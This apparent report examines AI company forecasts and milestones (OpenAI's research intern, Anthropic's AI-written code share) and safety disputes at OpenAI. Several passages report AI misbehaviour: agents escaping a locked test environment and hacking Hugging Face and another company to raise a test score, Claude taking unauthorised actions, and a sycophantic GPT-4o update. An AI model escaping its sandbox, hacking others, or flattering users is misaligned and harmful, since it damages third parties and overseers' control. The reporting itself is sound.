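iPhone buyers sued Apple for false advertising in March 2025. Apple settled in May 2026 for $250 million, without admitting fault, according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. The settlement covers about 37 million devices bought in the United States, and owners can claim between $25 and $95 for each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment*. A judge approved it in July, as Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*, reported.

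Apple took in $69.1 billion from iPhones in the last quarter of 2024, so the settlement equaled about eight hours of iPhone sales. Most of those phones would have sold anyway, but in a Morgan Stanley survey, about half of the iPhone owners who hadn't bought the new model said the delayed AI tools had influenced their decision. A payment of that size is unlikely to stop a company from announcing a feature too early if the announcement sells even a small share of its phones.

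Nover reports in *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* that, the day after the buyers sued, Apple moved responsibility for Siri from its head of AI, John Giannandrea, to Rockwell, who had created its Vision Pro headset. In December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire, and it split the AI staff among three other executives, including Federighi, who had helped present the new Siri in June 2024. Walker had told the staff that Giannandrea and Federighi shared "intense personal accountability" for the delay.

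In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the investors' suit, arguing that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. That argument applies less to what Cook said in January 2025. The suit also includes claims about Apple's App Store, which overlap with a case before the Supreme Court. On 17 July 2026, the judge paused the suit until the Supreme Court rules and set a status hearing for 2 February 2027, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, the investors' law firm. If the suit survives, Apple may have to hand over internal messages that would show what its executives expected, and when.

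## Research milestones at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the milestones AI companies set are for work inside their own laboratories, where outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and later said this had come true at his company. How far each was right depends on definitions that neither gave at the time of the original prediction.

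### What counts as an intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's goal of building an AI researcher in an October 2025 livestream. He thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He added in a written summary, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

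Altman was therefore open about setting a target that OpenAI might miss, unlike Musk with his near-certain dates for Tesla. But nobody can use the forecast to check Altman's calibration, because he could have called the intern "plausible" whether he gave it a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

Altman also did not specify what the intern would have to do. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap on which the intern would use a great deal of computing power to significantly accelerate researchers' work. By March 2026 the description included a task length, and *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could handle work that would take a person a few days.

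OpenAI announced the success on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "few days" had already been public for six months, and the definition is a fair description of an intern, who normally gets well-defined tasks and a supervisor. But it leaves out the significant acceleration on Pachocki's roadmap. The report discusses acceleration separately, as something OpenAI's staff broadly believe is happening, not as a condition for success.

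### What OpenAI measured

Much of the report's data describes how heavily researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The second figure measures running time, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculated that it equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, added up over many agents running at once. If a researcher runs four agents on the same bug for two hours and keeps one of the fixes, that counts as a full agent-workday.

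OpenAI acknowledged that figures such as experiments per researcher are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. The drop in questions that researchers posted in one of the main internal channels for technical help may be more informative, because nobody had a reason to exaggerate it. One team also stopped holding help sessions. Agents had apparently taken over some work that colleagues used to do.

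The report also covers how often agents succeed. An AI classifier judged the results of tasks that researchers had assigned, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's update of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration*, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

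| Time the task would take a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months. But a task of a few days is longer than any in the table, and an agent that fails at two-thirds of one-day tasks when working alone will presumably fail at more of the longer ones. This does not refute OpenAI's announcement, because people can direct the intern under OpenAI's definition. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system "can carry out" multi-day tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten.

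Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a researcher switched from delegating equal numbers of the two to delegating three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% without any improvement in the agent. The success rate can also understate an agent's improvement if researchers respond by giving it harder work.

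Infobae describes an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. By that standard, "intern" may understate the agents' ability, though people who build a model are not neutral judges of it.

None of these figures measures how much faster research advances. To measure that, OpenAI used its own version of an index from Epoch AI, a research group, which combines many test scores into one number for a model's overall ability. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and extra computing power may explain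 some of the difference, but the gain is far smaller than a threefold increase in research.

### Sixteen minutes or three hours

AI forecasters often describe a model's ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can complete. The best-known chart of this measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and shows task length doubling every few months. In early 2026 the best model on the chart could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time.

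Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates of how long a task AI agents can handle, based on test scores, with data that OpenAI and Google have published about real work by their staff. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for impossible assignments and faulty tools. The estimates based on test scores were still 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

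An agent can do well on METR's tests and still struggle with a job that an OpenAI researcher would finish in a morning. This is partly because test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are less common in real research. METR also measures how long a task would take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code might need a tenth of the time.

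The required success rate makes an equally large difference. OpenAI's agents complete tasks of two to four hours nearly half the time, but reach 80% only on tasks of around 16 minutes. If three hours is typical of the longer tasks, requiring 80% reliability instead of roughly 50% shortens the task about elevenfold. A company that promises an agent for "tasks of a few days" without stating a success rate leaves the promise open to readings that differ at least that much in task length.

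### Ninety per cent of which code

Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean 90% of all code produced, and a photo caption on the article omitted the "may". The same week, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the share would be more like 20% to 30%.

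The forecast was due to come true between June and September 2025. In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed even the claim that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Drawing on private conversations with Anthropic employees and on Amodei's public statements, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning lines accepted into code that other staff use or that the company might deploy. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

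Anthropic's later figures for AI-written code vary just as much depending on who gives them. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads its coding tool Claude Code, put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. Both figures appear in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* (Nolan, 2026). Humans would write three times as much of the code at 70% as at 90%. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's finance chief as saying "90%-plus" on a podcast but doesn't indicate what he was counting.

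The most precise figure comes from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who reported in June 2026 that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May. A popular social media post still turned this into a claim about 80% of the engineers, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. The Decoder reported that the share exceeded 90% when Anthropic included scripts and experimental code.

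The table measures lateness from September 2025, the end of Amodei's window.

| What "the code" means | Evidence | How late the forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| All professional code | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025; 29% of American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a study published in January 2026 (both in Nolan) | At least four months, and probably far more |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 | Probably between eight months and a year |
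| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025, more than 90% by June 2026 | Nine months at most, and perhaps hardly at all |
| Merged lines on Anthropic's most automated teams | Around 90% by October 2025 | A month at most |

The estimate for merged lines assumes that the odds of AI having written a given line grow by the same percentage each month. Those odds are 1 to 1 at a 50% share, 4 to 1 at 80%, and 9 to 1 at 90%. If they took seven months to grow from 1 to 4, they would take about 11 months to grow from 1 to 9, which gives September 2026. The true date may be earlier because "more than 80%" could mean 85%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had already passed 90% in May.

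Reading Amodei's forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone is charitable, since he spoke of "the code" without naming his company. Krishna's forecast was much closer for the industry as a whole. At Anthropic, though, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world*. Predicting a change that large up to a year too early is a much smaller error than expecting the share to stop at 30%.

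Redwood Research also tried to score the forecast, interpreting "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months. That leaves a 35% chance of failure, which was the actual outcome on the merged-lines reading. A critic who had given failure an 80% chance would have beaten Amodei on this single question by a modest log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. A one-bit lead means having given the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did.

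### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Even if nobody disputed the 90% figure, it would be a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which raises AI's share of the code without adding much value. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. One reader expected a larger gain, objecting that a gain this small would require much worse code than a good company normally accepts.

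Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day by hand in 2024 and now ships 800. If AI writes 87.5% of them, the engineer still writes 100 by hand. AI could therefore write "more than 80%" of the code while humans write as much as they did before AI, although the accounts of Anthropic engineers who have stopped writing code suggest that many write far less.

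Anthropic has since proposed a better measure, an index of research automation that uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company drew the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, so someone still had to judge the level of each piece of work. Even so, "half of our research at AL4 by next August" would be a much clearer forecast than "90% of the code".

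### Making a milestone checkable

A company can make a milestone checkable by defining it before work starts, naming the measure and the passing score, and letting someone else judge the result. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI handled every step of its research intern milestone itself, from setting the goal to publishing the grade. Latent Space reported that Pachocki, whose roadmap had included the intern, also declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the intern he had wanted.

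In October 2025 OpenAI could have defined the goal as an agent completing, by 30 September 2026, at least half of 60 research tasks that had each taken its staff two to four days, with no more than two human interventions per task. An outside evaluator would draw the tasks at random, so that OpenAI could not pick easy ones, and only from work finished after the model's training, so that the answers could not have been in the training data. It would then be clear whether the agent had met the goal, even if people disagreed about whether half was the right threshold.

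Amodei didn't specify which code his forecast covered. "Ninety per cent of the lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase in September 2025" would have been specific enough, and Anthropic could have published the actual figure in October. Redwood Research suggested putting such numbers in official documents, like the reports that accompany new models, which it trusts more than executives' remarks in interviews.

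Outside review has limits. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research, and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check all of the reasoning. Outsiders can also misjudge progress, and in this case the optimists at Anthropic had been closer to the truth. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

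OpenAI still has time to improve on the intern for its March 2028 goal. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have "a true automated AI researcher" by then and to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Pachocki's roadmap described a system that could complete large research projects independently. The hard part is probably defining where the ideas come from. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, Infobae reported. Without a rule for dividing credit between people and AI, OpenAI could reasonably announce an automated researcher at almost any point in the next few years.

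### When an ambitious target becomes a bad forecast

OpenAI had good reasons to name a date it might miss. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, and a shared goal can help teams working on different problems decide what to do first. A deadline can also speed people up, as it did the students in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial study, but it helps less when a research team does not yet know whether its method will work.

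Publishing the target also gave regulators and rival researchers more warning of what OpenAI was trying to build. Redwood Research criticized Amodei but praised him for making predictions at all, and worried that attacking incorrect predictions would discourage executives from making any. It asked for more forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they had come true.

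An ambitious target does no harm as long as the company keeps a separate forecast. The target starts to distort the forecast when nobody can suggest a later date without seeming disloyal, as happened with phone software at Nokia. It can also distort how the company judges whether the target has been met. As the date approaches, a team that cannot show faster research may be tempted to count agent-hours instead, and managers who want a high share of AI-written code can get one by telling staff to use AI for everything.

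Different decisions also need different dates from the same forecast. A company deciding when to stop hiring junior researchers should wait until the AI intern is very likely to work. The people who build safeguards for it should be ready by the earliest date when it has a serious chance of arriving, perhaps 10%, in case it comes sooner than expected. An ambitious target can therefore be useful for planning safeguards but badly misleading for decisions about hiring.

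Amodei's mistaken forecast about code did little harm, since few people outside Anthropic had to act on it by September 2025. But Anthropic has said it expects far more powerful AI by early 2027, and governments might well plan around that date. Redwood Research feared that if this forecast began to look wrong, Anthropic would admit the error late instead of revising the forecast during 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making progress look fast, but its plans for reducing the dangers of AI depend partly on people believing its warnings.

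## Launch schedules, safety staff and dissent at OpenAI, 2024–2026

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its research intern milestone, and it decides how much time and computing power its safety staff get. Since 2024, some safety staff have complained publicly that they got too little of both. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed accused the company of punishing them for their views, which it denies.

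### One week to test GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It then drew up a Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply it. According to a Washington Post report from that July, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who spoke to the newspaper anonymously.

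A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, replied that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

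Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week and disagree about whether that was enough. The best evidence would be a capacity assessment from before the launch, but nobody has published one. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that the schedule left little room for a different result.

The fallback plan was a sensible way to keep a public date without committing to an untested model, but it could help only if the tests found the problem. If each week of testing has a 50% chance of exposing a particular flaw, four weeks have a 94% chance. The preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time to do so.

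The team member recalled that afterwards they said, "Let's not do it again". In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. A spokesperson said it was not "very fair" to say the company had reduced its testing, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised to do or whether it had done so. Staff who don't know how much testing the company promised can't easily object when a schedule leaves too little time for it.

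That same month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, calls the launch "the wrong call".

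The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they had no measurements to support their concern. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good. Its explanation of the decision to launch did not mention a deadline, so the case shows OpenAI favoring better-looking data over a warning, with no sign that the schedule played a part.

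### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to solve the problem within four years and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to that share. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

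One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure falls short on the first two readings but is consistent with the first three years of the third. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, well before the fourth year. The words "to date" also fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had then grown fivefold, the full pledge would have come to only 4% of the new total.

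A vague pledge is a poor basis for planning research. If the team needed a fifth of the chips to finish in four years, it could not expect to finish on time with a fiftieth. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike confirmed part of this under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging the remaining staff to change the culture themselves. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that OpenAI would focus much more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

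That is a reasonable reason to spend the chips elsewhere, but Altman and Brockman gave it only after the team had gone without them, and they did not announce a smaller pledge that anyone could have used for planning. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

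### The price of criticism

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because of agreements they had signed or might have to sign. OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and would fix the paperwork. Later that month, the company released former employees from the clause and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, CNBC reported.

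These terms are the strongest evidence that OpenAI discouraged criticism, because they were in writing and don't require guessing at a manager's motives. The company never enforced them, but that is only a partial defence, since a threat doesn't need to be carried out if people obey it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he gave up equity to keep his freedom to criticise. Other former staff may have kept quiet instead, so the public record before May 2024 probably understates their objections. The terms did not stop current employees from arguing with their managers.

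### A letter that executives signed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI itself backed the effort in a statement that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab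 Employee Open Letter*.

The chief scientist's signature on the letter suggests that OpenAI did not silence everyone worried about safety. But employees take little risk in signing something their employer endorses, so the letter is weak evidence about what happens to people who oppose the company. The signers were also writing about the speed of AI development in general, and did not dispute any of OpenAI's own delivery dates.

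On 7 August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Astra had played no part in the hack but had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The company also announced a two-week pause in training. It covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models meant for release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. But OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, The Stack reported. Anthropic also paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Axios (2026).

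The pause and the delay are evidence that OpenAI does not always put launch dates first. But both came after its agents had broken into other companies, when continuing as normal would have been hard to defend. When the GPT-4o testers had only a complaint about the timetable, OpenAI kept the launch date.

### Three dismissals

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang, a programme manager, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" and coined the term "pacing".

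The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In August Balesni was promoting a proposal that AI companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, which gives researchers a way to catch misbehaviour. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

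On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect, according to Balesni, and asked several employees to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in simultaneous meetings. All three and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information.

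The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
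| Wang | Reading an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and that Korbak believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

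OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, which Financial Express printed in full, it described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to.

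OpenAI has not named the information that it says the researchers mishandled. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that it may have legal reasons for keeping quiet, but he thinks the company's record justifies scepticism. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has since said that the leak allegation was a pretext and that he was dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

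An honest investigation might have led to the same three people, even though it looks suspicious that all of them were outspoken about safety. The leak concerned the design of a model, and OpenAI suspected an outside safety researcher. Investigators would naturally start with employees who talked to such researchers, and those employees would tend to care most about safety.

A better test is how OpenAI treats people who do the same things without criticising it. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The company's explanation looks weaker if other OpenAI engineers use them for work and keep their jobs, and stronger if it has dismissed people from its sales or chip teams for similar conduct. Nobody has published such a comparison, and no public evidence shows conclusively who spoke to The Information or what the deleted messages contained.

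Whatever the motive, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three have a stake in the dispute and are passing on what others told them, but the claim fits the research on employee silence. Korbak had earlier posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. Colleagues who saw a security guard walk him out can't tell from OpenAI's statement which rule to avoid breaking.

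### Disagreement, overruling and punishment

The evidence that staff disagreed with OpenAI's leaders is much better than the evidence that the company punished them for it.

| Dispute | What it concerned | Did staff disagree? | Did leaders overrule them? | Did OpenAI punish dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | A launch date | Yes, by anonymous accounts | Yes on the date, though with a fallback plan | No known case, but the sources feared it |
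| Superalignment computing power, 2023–24 | Resources for a four-year research target | Yes, and Leike said so publicly | Yes, according to several sources | No known case |
| Exit terms, 2024 | Freedom to criticise | Yes | No, OpenAI withdrew the terms | It threatened to in writing, but says it never did |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model's behaviour | Some testers had doubts | Yes, as OpenAI admits | No known case |
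| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The speed of AI in general | Not clearly, since OpenAI backed the letter | No | No known case |
| Dismissals, 2026 | Secrecy, monitoring and outside access | Yes | Partly, since METR got only limited access | Disputed |

Only the GPT-4o testing dispute was directly about a launch date. The Superalignment dispute was about capacity, and it affected a research deadline. The 2026 dismissals concerned safety more generally, and none of the three has said that OpenAI punished them for predicting a product delay. The dismissals could still make forecasts worse, because an engineer who is afraid to discuss monitoring may also hesitate to say that testing will take another month.

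The table covers only disputes that became public, so it cannot show how often OpenAI's managers accepted a concern or were right to overrule one.

### Whistleblower rules and outside assessors

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. About half the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signers asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

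Companies have good reason to resist that last request, because it would let an employee decide when the internal process had failed and then disclose secrets that a competitor could use. The letter was also not binding. That summer a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Senator Schatz's office published their letter.

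California has since made some of these protections law through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Such a case could bring out the kind of evidence missing from the OpenAI dispute.

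SB 53, however, protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

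A tester who thinks a launch needs three more weeks would rarely meet the danger test. The tester might have a better case by citing the company's own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. If the company promised a test in its framework and the schedule leaves it out, the complaint is about a violation of the act, although a company can reduce that exposure by promising less in its framework.

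The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect whistleblowing employees, including those who report dangers that are not illegal under existing law. It would also bar companies from making staff waive those rights in employment agreements. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, employees outside California depend on various older laws written for other industries.

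Outside assessors could find problems without waiting for an employee to risk speaking up. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Altman had promised in September to expand outside access at OpenAI too, and in November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports, and OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot.

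Anthropic also told its staff not to share model architectures with METR, because of the risk of leaks. That is a reasonable precaution, but it could keep the assessors from examining the change that worried Balesni most, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. Access to documents also won't reveal doubts that nobody wrote down, so the assessors need employees who feel free to talk to them. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess".

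## Staff estimates of what AI can do

Companies that plan around AI often rely on their staff's estimates of how much it helps them. A manager who hears that AI tools save a fifth of the team's time will schedule eight weeks for ten weeks' work. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff to help decide whether a new model could replace a junior researcher, an ability that brings extra safety requirements under the company's rules. Both uses assume that people can tell how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR tested this on experienced programmers, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

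### A trial decided by coin flips

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

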